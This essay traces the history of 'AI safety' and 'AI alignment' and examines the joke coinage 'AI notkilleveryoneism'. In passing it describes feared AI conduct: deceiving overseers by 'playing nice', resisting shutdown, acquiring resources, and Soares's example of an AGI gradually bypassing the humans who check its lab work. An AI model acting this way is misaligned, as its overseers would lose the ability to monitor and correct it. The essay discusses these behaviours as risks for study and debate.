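# “AI notkilleveryoneism” as a name for preventing human extinction by AI

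## What “AI safety” and “AI alignment” meant before the new term

AI notkilleveryoneism is a half-joking name for work on stopping advanced AI from killing all humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of that outcome, and others promoted the word around 2023. By then, two older names for the work, “AI safety” and “AI alignment”, also covered problems such as biased loan decisions and rude chatbots. Some people who worried mainly about extinction felt that others had taken their terms and made them less specific. Whether that complaint is fair depends on what the terms originally meant, which the people who used them disagree about.

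### The case for fearing extinction

The fear concerns superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) outlines the usual argument. As AI systems become more capable, they will also become more agentic, meaning roughly that they will pursue long-term goals through many steps without human supervision. Developers reward a modern system for good behaviour during training and hope that it learns the right goal, rather than writing the goal in by hand. This can fail in two ways. The reward may track something slightly different from what the developers wanted (reward misspecification), or the system may learn a goal that matched the right one in training but departs from it in new situations (goal misgeneralisation). Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so systems with very different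 goals would all have reason to acquire them, a tendency called instrumental convergence. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would then compete with humans for resources and have reason to stop them from switching it off. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave the podcast AXRP (2021) the stock example of an AI that wants the long-run future to contain a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish.

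Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes it, training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce behaviour that training rewards, and the same drives lead to catastrophe once the AI is much more powerful or meets inputs unlike those in its training. The forum post *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that present techniques for correcting AI depend on human supervision, and that humans will not be able to reliably supervise a system that outperforms them. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who was a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, adds in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that a clever enough AI might “play nice” to deceive its overseers. He also notes that companies plan to reach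 superintelligence by having AI design better AI, so the result might work quite differently from any system on which people have tried present methods.

People who accept this outline still disagree about how bad things look. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats the worry about strange drives as real but less pressing than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, particularly for AIs of intermediate capability. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that far too few people are working on the problem, but that it is solvable.

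### Definitions of “alignment”

Christiano described the history of the word “alignment” in a comment on *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.*, a forum post from around the start of 2023. Much of the following account of the word's early users relies on his memory. He first met it in the phrase “value alignment”, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell used for matching an AI's utility function (the scale on which it ranks outcomes) to the values of the human race. This is a demanding standard.

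In a 2014 paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, used “aligned” to describe a smarter-than-human system that “reliably pursues beneficial goals”. MIRI's staff did not always use the word this way. Soares (2017), then its executive director, gave a talk at Google on aligning smarter-than-human AI with its operators' goals, which may benefit nobody else.

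The philosopher Nick Bostrom preferred the term “control problem”. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) treated it as a principal–agent problem, which arises when one party acts on behalf of another and may have interests of its own. Here the principal is a human and the agent is the AI they built. Christiano also wrote of “AI control” until 2017, when he switched to “alignment” at the suggestion of MIRI and Rob Bensinger, who proposed it as a synonym for Bostrom's term. The two terms are not exact synonyms. If an AI might have different preferences from its operator, locking it in a very secure box would be a form of control. Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) explained that alignment means avoiding the difference in preferences altogether.

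In the same post, of 7 April 2018, Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator, H, if it “is trying to do what H wants it to do”. He compared it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help, and who remains aligned even after misunderstanding an instruction or failing to foresee a side effect. If the AI buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H really prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned, because it was trying to do what H wanted. Since the definition covers only motives, more knowledge would make the AI a better assistant without making it more aligned. He admitted that the definition was very imprecise, because nobody quite knows what it means for a machine to intend something, and “what H wants” is even harder to define.

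Christiano had earlier used the term more broadly. *AI alignment topics*, his note on research funding, defined alignment as building AI systems which “robustly advance human interests”. The field did not immediately settle on his later, narrower definition. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, a literature survey from December 2018 (Carroll, 2018), found no single accepted definition, though Christiano's had gained some ground. By the time of the AXRP interview, Christiano was saying “intent alignment” when he wanted to be specific.

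Yudkowsky's definition is older than Christiano's and by far the widest. *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky 2015) uses the term for all research on how to develop sufficiently advanced machine intelligences so that “running them produces good outcomes in the real world”. Arbital's *AI alignment* entry, a fuller copy of the same text, compares AI to a rocket, which somebody has to point in a particular direction once it exists. Yudkowsky's definition is broader than this comparison, which suggests the fairly narrow task of choosing a goal. It also includes questions that have little to do with that task, such as how quickly an AI might gain in capability after it passes certain thresholds.

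### A chatbot that follows instructions

The differences between these definitions mattered little while no AI system could do much, but they began to matter with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet, and it did not follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for “apple” did better to type a short list of fruits with their French names, put “apple” at the end and let the model continue the pattern. Krueger uses this example to show that the model already had the ability but lacked anything like a wish to do as it was told. OpenAI then trained a version called InstructGPT to follow instructions. Kahn (2022) reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* that the company announced this on 27 January 2022 as significant progress on the alignment problem.

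Was it? Christiano gave an explicit answer for his own definition. The other answers below are inferences from the wording.

| Definition of alignment | Does training a chatbot to follow instructions count? |
|---|---|
| Russell: the AI's utility function matches human values | Not by itself. The model learns to do what a user asks, and users can ask for things that most people would abhor. |
| MIRI: a smarter-than-human system reliably pursues beneficial goals | No. InstructGPT was not smarter than a human. |
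| Bostrom: a human keeps control of a superintelligence | No, on a strict reading, because there was no superintelligence to control. |
| Christiano: the AI is trying to do what its operators want | Yes, if the model already understands the instructions and learns to comply with them. If it learns to understand them better, that is an improvement in capability. |
| Yudkowsky: all research that bears on whether advanced AI turns out well | Only if the technique also helps with far more advanced systems, which is a matter of dispute. |

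*OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.* defined alignment most strictly. It argued that if InstructGPT failed to follow a simple instruction, it lacked capability, and that toxic or biased answers were not misalignment either. It said the goal of alignment was that AI should not kill everyone, and that nobody should dilute that goal. The post also speculated about OpenAI's motives, suggesting that the company might be engaged in “alignment-washing”, by analogy with greenwashing. One commenter replied that the post offered little evidence for this, and the post's author agreed that the charge was very speculative.

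Krueger's complaint is subtler and, to my mind's-eye reader of the table, easier to defend.

AI alignment went from being seen as nonsense to being central to the field almost overnight, and the term changed meaning in the process. Researchers now used "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want, when it had originally meant getting an AI to *want* to do what people want. Success at the first doesn't guarantee the second, because a model may behave well in every test for reasons that nobody has checked. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argued similarly, from outside the community, that much of this work addressed the old problem of building a product that people will pay for and made no progress on preventing human extinction.

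### How “safety” widened

“AI safety” has had both a broad and a narrow sense for most of its history. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the early technical agenda, describes “unintended and harmful behavior” arising from the poor design of real-world systems. That description covers a self-driving car that crashes and almost any other unreliable product. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that the narrow sense, which is limited to catastrophe, is as old as the phrase itself. They cite MIRI, which said safety research was needed because an AI's incentives might conflict catastrophically with what people want.

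“AI safety” came to include bias and offensive output largely with the arrival of chatbots. Krueger recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that racial and gender bias were major targets of the first safety work on language models. Researchers' tests of model safety included hate speech, sexual content and offensive language. In July 2023, Snoswell (2023), in *What is ‘AI alignment’?*, listed bias, misuse and labour exploitation as the concrete issues of AI safety and described alignment as a speculative distraction from them. Governments then used the term broadly too. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, found that the mandate of the new AI Safety Institute in the United States ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Companies also applied the term to decisions about which ethnicities an image generator should depict.

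People who cared chiefly about extinction had noticed the drift and switched to “alignment”. The forum post *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* observed that “AI safety” had come to mean ethical and security concerns, and that people in the rationality community, the circle around Yudkowsky's writings, preferred “alignment” for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, by a researcher who also favoured “alignment”, remarked that this word's meaning was shifting too, on “the semantic treadmill”, and that it might soon need replacing.

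### Whether anyone took the words

According to Krueger, “AI safety” meant existential safety within the community, or work on reducing existential risk from AI. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* he dates the adoption of the term to around 2015 and interprets it as an attempt to make the subject respectable by including work such as making self-driving cars safer. The attempt partly succeeded. Yarin Gal, Krueger's fellow research director at the UK institute, was happy to call himself an AI safety researcher, but not an AI existential safety researcher. By then, others had popularised “AI existential safety” to counter the dilution. “Alignment” came into use at about the same time as “safety” for the problem of a superintelligence that goes rogue, and in his 2021 doctoral thesis Krueger described it as the more popular term and the more specific to existential safety. More recently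 a researcher told him, “I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff”, and Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

If this account is right, the community itself deliberately broadened the term “AI safety” to win over people who did not share its main worry, and those people then used the term for their own concerns.

In a comment under *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.*, Christiano denied that “alignment” had ever meant “AI doesn't kill everyone”. Russell, MIRI and Bostrom had all defined it more broadly. He thought the community itself was bad at defining its terms, equivocated about them and smuggled complicated empirical claims into its definitions, so there was no pure usage for outsiders to corrupt. He considered Yudkowsky's definition the worst. If alignment is whatever makes advanced AI turn out well, then anyone who believes their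 work will do this may call it alignment, and the only way to exclude them is to win an argument about the future of AI. Christiano thought people should name the problem they want to work on, and he had little sympathy for Yudkowsky's complaints about linguistic drift.

The original poster later conceded that "alignment" had never referred exclusively to existential risk, though it usually had on LessWrong, the rationality community's main forum. He narrowed his complaint to the claim that some of what OpenAI called alignment was really capability. The surviving definitions support Christiano, since none of them says that alignment is about keeping people alive. But the complainants also had some basis for their view. MIRI, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were all writing about machines much more advanced than a chatbot of 2022, so a reader could reasonably have taken extinction to be the subject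 even though it wasn't in the definition.

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argues that the narrow meaning of “safety” is the newer one. She told Albergotti that academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams were the first to define the problem, and that their work always took a broad view. The UK's AI Safety Institute tried in late 2023 to limit the term to technical issues with future advanced AI, while the US vice president was talking about young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers.

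This history has problems. Albergotti reports that for most of the preceding decade “AI safety” referred to the work of a small group concerned with catastrophe, and that people who studied algorithmic bias saw themselves as working in a separate field. Krueger remembers the same separation. Nelson may well be right that research on unsafe algorithms was broad from the start, but that does not show that the researchers called it AI safety. The British institute is also an awkward example of narrowness, because its own introductory document lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety.

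*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), the most systematic treatment of the question, cites that document as part of its evidence. Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that concepts related to harm tend to expand over time. They expand vertically to include milder cases and horizontally to include new kinds of cases. For example, "bullying" once meant intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It crept vertically when people applied it to single or unintended acts, and horizontally when they applied it to adults in offices.

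Fearnley and Habli measure creep from the meaning of safety in safety science, the engineering discipline behind the standards for cars and industrial equipment. There a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They chose this baseline because many writers regard AI safety as an extension of safety science, because international standards embody it, and because engineers broadly agree on what it means. They then compared it with recent papers, government documents and statements by research organisations. They found that safety had crept vertically to include emotional wellbeing, and horizontally to include systemic injustice and, more surprisingly, existential risk. By the engineering definition, then, people who complain that the term has been diluted are themselves using an expanded meaning of it.

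How much this shows depends on where the history starts. Fearnley and Habli did not trace the phrase “AI safety” year by year through a body of texts, and they acknowledge that their comparison is partly between safety in general and AI safety in particular. In a history that started with the people who made “AI safety” the name of a field, around 2015, existential risk would be present from the outset and bias would be the addition. The paper undermines any claim that extinction is the natural or original meaning of “safety” in general, but it does not contradict Krueger's account of what his own community meant.

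Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion was good. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that the boundaries of a field affect which research gets priority and which experts governments consult, so excluding work on bias or privacy may leave preventable harm in place. They use this argument against any attempt to set up a separate discipline for existential risk alone, whatever its name. Albergotti takes the opposite view, citing the American agency for workplace safety, which protects workers from physical injury. He suggests it would do that job worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. Yudkowsky likewise asked in his article for one name for preventing extinction and another for fair lending by banks.

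## Who proposed the word and how its parts work

“AI notkilleveryoneism” is one of those two names. Yudkowsky certainly promoted it, but it is harder to establish whether he invented it, because its first use is uncertain and the people who mentioned it early on did not say where they had come across it.

### The dated record

The earliest use with a definite date is on the website of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. On 21 March 2023, MIRI (2023) published a post about a class of “AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem” that its author thought had gone largely unrecognised. The word appears in the opening note, explained only by the older term in brackets. An author introducing a new word would probably have explained it further, so many of MIRI's readers presumably already knew it.

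Christiano seems to have come across the word earlier. In a comment on the history of "alignment", also circulated as *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, he calls it a "recent amusing proposal". He was replying to a forum post from around the start of 2023, and most comments on such posts arrive within days, so the proposal was probably circulating by January. Christiano does not name the proposer, but in the next sentence he grumbles about "Eliezer's complaints about linguistic drift", which suggests he had Yudkowsky in mind.

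The dictionary entry *AI notkilleveryoneism* on legost.in, which reuses data from the volunteer-written Wiktionary, states that Yudkowsky coined the word in 2023 but gives no supporting quotation. Christiano called the proposal recent at the start of 2023, so somebody may have made it in the last weeks of 2022.

There is better evidence that Yudkowsky helped spread the word. In a LessWrong argument over whether “doomer” was a fair label for people who expect catastrophe from AI, one commenter wrote that he had “recently led a campaign” to replace “AI safety” and “AI alignment” with “AI notkilleveryoneism”. The commenter credited him with promoting the word but didn't say who invented it. Yudkowsky is still the most likely inventor, and the most likely date is around the turn of 2022 to 2023.

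By 10 May 2023, Worley (2023) had used the word as the title of a short piece, *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, about how much easier the subject had become to raise. Worley credited this change to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause in AI development, and to Yudkowsky's rebuttal of it.

### The phrase behind the word

That rebuttal was *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an essay Yudkowsky wrote for *Time* magazine in March 2023. He argued that a six-month pause would be far too short. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman intelligence safe could reasonably take at least half that long. By safety he meant only “not killing literally everyone”, not perfect safety. He argued that even this would be hard to achieve, because engineers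 normally learn from their failures and nobody would survive a failure here.

Writing for the general readers of *Time*, Yudkowsky kept the old word and added a qualification. "Notkilleveryoneism" is made from the qualification alone.

The phrase is older than any known use of the word. Soares's post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, from 7 October 2022, quotes Yudkowsky on what he meant by calling alignment difficult. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as a human across most kinds of mental work.) Yudkowsky wrote that almost all of the difficulty lay in getting to “less than certainty of killing literally everyone”. He would count the problem as solved if anybody survived, by whatever method.

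Soares took a numerical definition from him. He would call an AGI safe if deploying it carried no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Soares explained this lax-sounding threshold with an analogy from computing. A randomised circuit that gives the right answer 51 per cent of the time is already most of the way to being reliable, since an engineer can run it many times and take the majority answer. Similarly, he thought, anyone who could get a powerful AGI down to even odds of disaster would have done most of the work and could probably bring the odds much lower. The analogy is loose, because repetition helps a circuit whose errors are independent, whereas a flaw in an AI's goals would be present in every copy. But Soares needed only the weaker claim that reaching even odds is harder than lowering them from there.

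Readers of the same post were also making up similar joke words. One argued that people should concentrate on preventing harm for now and wait until the danger had receded to advocate “using-AI-to-bring-a-good-future-ism”. Nothing connects this reader with the later coinage, but the joke shows that people in this circle would turn a whole clause into an “-ism” to name a goal exactly.

### Why Yudkowsky gave up “AI safety”

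The commenter who described Yudkowsky's campaign complained that the movement had no acceptable name, because “doomer” was rude and “AI safety” now supposedly belonged to different people with a different political programme. When another reader asked who these people were, the reply quoted Yudkowsky as saying that “AI safety” now meant “short-term publishable, fundable, ‘relatable’ topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing”.

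Most of this is about incentives. A researcher who needs papers and grants will do better with a problem that exists today than with one that may arise in twenty years, and better still if outsiders can grasp it immediately. If enough researchers choose their topics this way and call the result AI safety, the term's meaning will change without anyone planning it. Yudkowsky's sentence ends with a political jibe, which probably made some readers less sympathetic to the rest.

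His readers were unsure whom he meant. One guessed he meant Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her criticism of bias in AI systems, and people who think like her. Another replied that Yudkowsky was wrong, because the usual name for that work was AI ethics. The objection is partly right, since Krueger and Albergotti both remember the two groups as separate, with separate names. But they also describe "AI safety" spreading to cover the concerns of both, which is what Yudkowsky was complaining about.

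The remark does not mention companies, and there is only weak evidence that Yudkowsky wanted a word too blunt for a marketing department. That aim would fit the mood of the time, since the forum post that prompted Christiano's comment had accused OpenAI of “alignment-washing”. The closest thing to a statement of it comes from the same commenter in the “doomer” thread, who attributed his change of vocabulary to “entryism”, the practice of joining a movement in order to change it from within. The commenter predicted that the same thing would happen to a milder name such as “AI pessimist” if it caught on. However, entryism is a charge against people who enter the field, and a company can borrow a term for its advertisements without doing so.

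Christiano disliked the grievance but was happy to have a name for a specific area of work. So the word can be useful even if Yudkowsky's account of the old names is unfair. Whether it resists co-option depends on how it is built, not on what its inventor intended.

### “Kill everyone”

Most of what follows about the word's parts is analysis that does not rely on any known statement by Yudkowsky about them.

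“Kill everyone” describes an outcome. In a forum discussion about splitting the field's name in two, one commenter pointed out that nearly every human in recorded history would agree on whether someone had obeyed the instruction not to kill everyone. “Safe” has no such fixed meaning, and “aligned” already had at least five definitions when the new word appeared.

This clarity is limited because the word does not indicate what probability of AI killing everyone would be acceptable. Nobody would be alive to confirm that it had happened, so people have to argue about probabilities beforehand. Soares had to choose a percentage and a number of deaths to make his definition usable, and his number was a billion, far short of everyone. Taken literally, the word would also allow an AI to kill seven billion people and spare the rest, although nobody who uses it means to permit that.

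The word also doesn't specify who does the killing or how. Christiano reserved it for work on the risk that “your AI deliberately kills everyone”. “Your” excludes the danger from an AI that somebody else has built, and “deliberately” excludes a chatbot that gives a terrorist the recipe for a plague, because the human intends the deaths and the AI only helps. In his scheme, AI safety covers all negative impacts of AI, AI existential safety covers existential catastrophes, and notkilleveryoneism is one area within AI existential safety.

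Other writers gave the word a different scope. MIRI, in brackets, treats it as another name for alignment. The entry at legost.in defines it as AI safety aimed at preventing “harms such as literal human extinction”. Because “such as” makes extinction only one example, the definition also covers most of what the word was coined to exclude, including biased loan decisions. A reader who learned the word from that entry would have no reason to think it differed from “AI safety”, the term it was meant to replace.

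### “Not”

The “not” in the word sets only a minimum standard. An AI meets it if people are still alive after someone switches it on, even if it has done them no good, so even a pocket calculator meets it.

Soares had already objected to the word “safety” for a similar reason. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* he complained that the word reduced the problem to one of its parts and led people to think a harmless but useless AGI would count as a victory. Developers could already build systems that would not destroy the world, but they could not build one that was also powerful enough to stop anybody else from building a deadly one. He wanted to use AI to bring about a future close to the best possible, and he said that if “safety” led people to mistake a lesser goal for that one, they should drop the term. By this argument, notkilleveryoneism is a worse name than “safety” because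 it puts more emphasis on the lesser goal.

One reader of his post gave a good answer, arguing that a name is public messaging and that nearly everybody in AI already wants good outcomes. If researchers hear that the goal is to produce the best long-run future, they will assume it describes what they were already doing. Some will take it as permission to build more powerful systems as fast as they can, and others will think of an image classifier that makes fewer racist mistakes. Nobody needs to persuade researchers to make AI more capable, so a name should emphasize what they might neglect. The reader was defending “safety”, but the argument supports “notkilleveryoneism” better, because researchers are much less likely to think that their existing work on image classifiers is what “not killing everyone” means.

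Both points are right, but about different uses of a name. Notkilleveryoneism is plainly inadequate as a description of everything Soares hoped to achieve, but its narrowness is an advantage when telling a stranger which problem somebody works on. The minimal goal it names also leaves out futures in which people survive under the permanent control of machines, and some people who accept the danger think the stakes are even higher than extinction. Worley said it still felt weird to talk about stakes higher than “merely killing all humans”.

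### “-ism”

The ending "-ism" makes the word a name for a cause and, by extension, for the people who support it. Early on, MIRI used it to label a type of technical problem, as one might say "an alignment problem". Other forum writers have used it for a camp. One worried that AI Notkilleveryoneism would lose status if it started a moral quarrel with developers, and another observed that it had no consensus on most things.

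Unlike vegetarianism, notkilleveryoneism names a goal that almost everyone already shares. Its supporters differ from other people in believing that advanced AI may well kill everyone unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. The word takes this belief for granted, since a movement against killing everyone would have little point if nothing threatened to do so. A critic can therefore share the goal and still object to the name. Christiano had complained that the community smuggled complicated empirical claims into its definitions of alignment. The new word makes the goal more explicit, but it also contains an empirical claim.

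The pattern also transfers to other dangers. In an exchange about whether people should say “kill literally everyone” when they are not confident of it, one participant drew a comparison with concern about the Russian president, which he called “Putin not-kill-everybodyism”. He added that the two dangers differ in structure and that he was illustrating only a problem of communication. The phrase is still recognisable as a copy of the original, which suggests that readers treat the “-ism” as part of a formula that fits any threat.

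### The spelling

Christiano called the coinage amusing. The humour comes from running a blunt sentence together into a word that looks like a scholarly abstraction. “Preventing human extinction from AI” means nearly the same thing but is not funny. The word is also awkward to say aloud, and Christiano reported that he usually described the goal as “figuring out how to build an AI that won't deliberately kill us”.

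The unusual spelling should also make the word easier to search for. Searching for "safety" or "alignment" brings up pages about fire drills and wheel alignment, but almost everything that uses the word "notkilleveryoneism" should be about the subject. The benefit depends on consistent spelling, and writers vary it. Some add hyphens ("not-kill-everyone-ism"), and some capitalise each part ("NotKillEveryoneism"). One forum post had a section on the "notkilleverybodyism pitch", and a commenter who quoted that version marked it "[sic]", so at least one reader regarded "everyone" as the correct form.

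### “Our safest model yet”

A company can advertise a new chatbot as “our safest model yet” and support the claim fairly easily, because “safe” comes in degrees and does not specify the harm. The company might mean that the new model insults fewer users than the old one, or that it is less willing to explain how to pick a lock. A customer will take “safest” as praise without asking which was meant.

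The new word has no ready adjective, so the nearest equivalent the copywriter could use would be “our most notkilleveryoneist model yet”. That phrase sounds ridiculous and creates several other difficulties for the advertiser.

The comparison implies that the previous model was worse in the same respect. This does no harm with “safest”, because customers expect products to improve. Here it prompts them to ask how likely the previous model was to kill everyone, and how likely the new one is. If neither could have done so, the company is boasting about reducing a risk that never existed. If either could have, that danger is a much bigger problem for the company than its advertising.

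The usual evidence also stops being relevant. A fall in the rate of offensive replies supports "safest" reasonably well, but it is little evidence about whether a far more capable successor would try to kill people. The advertiser also cannot cite a successful trial, because no product sold so far has caused human extinction, so passing would not set this one apart.

This protection is narrower than it seems. It comes largely from the missing adjective, so it works best against claims about products. Because the word names a cause, a company could still announce that it is committed to AI notkilleveryoneism, or set up a notkilleveryoneism team and give it whatever work it likes. It would have to mention the possibility of killing everyone in its own publicity, which most companies would presumably find embarrassing, but a company that already talks openly about extinction would find it less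 so.

### “AI-don't-say-mean-things-ists”

Some forum writers gave the other side a matching name. In the discussion about splitting the field's name, the commenter who praised “don't kill everyone” for staying constant distinguished “AI-don't-kill-everyone-ists” from “AI-don't-say-mean-things-ists”. The commenter put both labels in quotation marks, so they may have come from somebody else, and it is unclear who drew the contrast first.

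The argument there was more about politics than advertising. The commenter reasoned that the "mean things" camp was unlikely to give up the words "alignment" and "safety", so the other camp should find a less ambiguous name and organise around it. Otherwise the public would associate preventing extinction with one political party's views on offensive speech. Voters who disliked those views would dismiss the warning about extinction as a new excuse for a policy they had already rejected, and lobbyists could not win them back as they might an offended politician. The party that approved would also have little reason to spend effort on the cause, since its supporters would have nowhere else to go. This differs from the case for a new name in Yudkowsky's remark about publishable topics, although both involve irritation with the political left.

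Another participant denied that the two concerns were separate, because both were about whether the people who build an AI can control what it does, including when somebody else is using it. If engineers cannot stop a chatbot from swearing when a user wants it to, the participant argued, they probably cannot stop a more powerful system from blowing up the planet when a user's instructions imply that it should. On this view, a user who tries and fails to get a rude answer has seen alignment working, because the system kept to its engineers' rule under pressure.

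The first commenter was not convinced, and pointed to chatbots that decline requests. A system that decides for itself whether to obey is quite different from one that works out what its user wants and does it, so training a machine to refuse or redirect some orders might be poor preparation for keeping a superintelligence under human direction.

The second participant is right on one point. People who fear extinction have reason to care whether a company can enforce its rules on swearing, because failure at this easy task suggests it would also fail at the hard one. Success is weaker evidence because, as Krueger said, a system can behave well in every test without having the goal of doing what people want.

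The “mean things” label caricatures the people it describes. It fits a developer working on a chatbot's manners, but it doesn't fit Alondra Nelson or the others who used “safety” to cover fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers, which are injuries rather than rudeness. The two labels are also unequal, because one describes the worst thing that could happen to humanity and the other describes a breach of etiquette. Anyone who accepts both has partly conceded which problem deserves the money.

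## Who adopted the word and whether companies stayed away from it

“AI notkilleveryoneism” caught on mainly among people who already read the forums where it started. They used it in technical posts, in jokes and in arguments about their own movement, and there is little sign that it spread much further. This makes it hard to test whether the word's bluntness keeps companies away, because a company gains nothing by using a term its customers have never heard.

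### Technical writing

The earliest firmly dated use of the word is in *Deep Deceptiveness*, a post by Nate Soares that MIRI published on 21 March 2023. It also appeared on LessWrong that day under his username, So8res. Soares introduced the post's problem by complaining that he could not find it in the recent research plans of OpenAI, DeepMind's alignment team or Anthropic. In this early use, the word marked a difference between what worried him and what the companies were writing about.

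Soares's example involves an AGI still in development that has been trained to avoid anything resembling deception. It is developing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell. It sends batches of instructions to a laboratory, where humans check them before running the experiments, which slows the work. Training has blocked the thought “cut out the operators” but not the ordinary habits of a good problem-solver, such as noticing a bottleneck and devoting some attention to it. Soares feared that a series of such habits, none of them deceptive by itself, could lead the system to bypass its human checkers. A company could make its chatbot perfectly polite without addressing this problem.

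Others did not always keep Soares's term. Johnson and Anand credit him and summarise his opening in *Deep Deceptiveness*, a set of course slides from the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology with the same title as his post, but they call the subject “AI Alignment”. This was a fair translation, since Soares himself had put “alignment” in brackets, but it removed the distinction that the new word was meant to make.

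MIRI also used other wording when introducing the subject to newcomers. The opening line of *The Problem*, which MIRI published on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August, calls the piece an introduction to “AI as an extinction threat”. That phrase is as explicit as “AI notkilleveryoneism” and needs no explaining.

One forum commenter wanted to rename the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, to some easy-to-say variation on “The Technical Research for AIdontkilleveryoneism Forum”, but admitted to having no good candidate. The commenter thought the site had always been intended for technical research on keeping AI from killing everyone, and that alignment research belonged there only as far as it helped with that.

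### Newsletters and memes

Worley used the word as the title of a short piece in May 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter about AI, also uses it, but without a count of his posts that include the word, it is hard to say how much he has helped keep it in use.

The word is probably most visible in the name of an X account, AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes. Victor Li and other volunteers compiled a large collection of memes, mostly from this account, for AI Safety Info, a website that answers newcomers' questions about AI risk. A user called plex announced the collection on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, and suggested that a good meme can make a key point memorable and help it spread. An undated copy of the announcement shows a score of 6 and no comments, which reflects interest in that one post and doesn't measure how many people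 followed the account.

Supporters of the cause who arranged the account's jokes for beginners called the collection the AI Safety Memes Wiki, using the name that Yudkowsky had wanted to abandon. This was sensible, because a beginner is far more likely to look for “AI safety”. The main obstacle for any replacement is that the people who most need to find the subject know only the old name.

### A tiny minority and a majority

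Some forum writers have used the word for their own side. In an undated exchange, evidently from after May 2023, one commenter contrasted “team ‘AI Notkilleveryoneism’” with “team ‘AI accelerationist’”, who want faster AI development. The commenter believed that most of humanity was already on the first team but lacked common knowledge of this. People in a majority may keep quiet because each thinks they are alone, so they first have to learn that most others agree with them.

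The other participant found this confusing. In a survey, 55 per cent of Americans had agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only 12 per cent had disagreed. Yet few people argued about the subject on forums. The participant wrote that AI Notkilleveryoneism was somehow “both a tiny minority and a majority at the same time”.

The puzzle goes away if the "-ism" can name either a goal, shared by anyone who doesn't want AI to kill everyone, or a movement, made up of the much smaller number of people who spend time or money on the problem. The survey is evidence only about the goal, because its respondents judged a soberly worded sentence about extinction, and nobody asked them what they thought of the coined word or whether they would apply it to themselves.

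### Newspapers and the public campaign

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (19 April 2026) is a long report on efforts to recruit online video-makers to warn the public about human extinction. It covers the people whom “AI notkilleveryoneism” describes but never uses the word. The reporter refers to the cause as one “sometimes dubbed AI safety” and uses that name throughout.

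Three years after Yudkowsky gave up on “AI safety”, a general newspaper was using the term specifically for the fear of extinction, and it quoted an advocate for fairness and accountability in AI as someone outside the “AI safety” camp. One article can't show how the press as a whole uses a term, but it does suggest that the old name had not been lost for good, at least among journalists. If so, Yudkowsky's complaint is weaker, and there is less need for a new name.

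The campaigners in the report had their own reasons for avoiding jargon, and they describe the danger as bluntly as Yudkowsky could wish, but in ordinary sentences. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded the research group Palisade, told the video-makers that terms such as “mesa-optimizers” mean nothing to the public. (A mesa-optimizer is a system that comes to pursue its own objective through training.) When he talks to strangers in bars and airports, he tells them, “I think we might all die.” ControlAI, a British campaign group, helped to make a video called “This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You”.

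By September 2026 headline writers were also using plain words for the idea that AI might kill everybody. That month's titles included Franzen's (2026) *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, LaBossiere's (2026) *Will AI Kill Us All?* and Geudens's (2026) *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*. The idea had become so familiar that writers could dispute it in a headline without needing a special word to introduce it, and a word that readers had to decode would have made a worse headline.

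There is no known official use by a government or an international body, which is what one would expect of a half-joke.

### Left with “doomer”

The commenter who described Yudkowsky's campaign thought it had failed and done some damage. By this account, the new term was unsuitable and few people had adopted it, so the movement no longer had a name that its members endorsed. Critics still needed a name for what the commenter considered a very significant political programme, on which people were spending tens of millions of dollars a year. The commenter saw a choice between the inaccurate “AI safety” and the rude “doomer”, chose “doomer”, and promised to switch as soon as the movement agreed on a name and used it.

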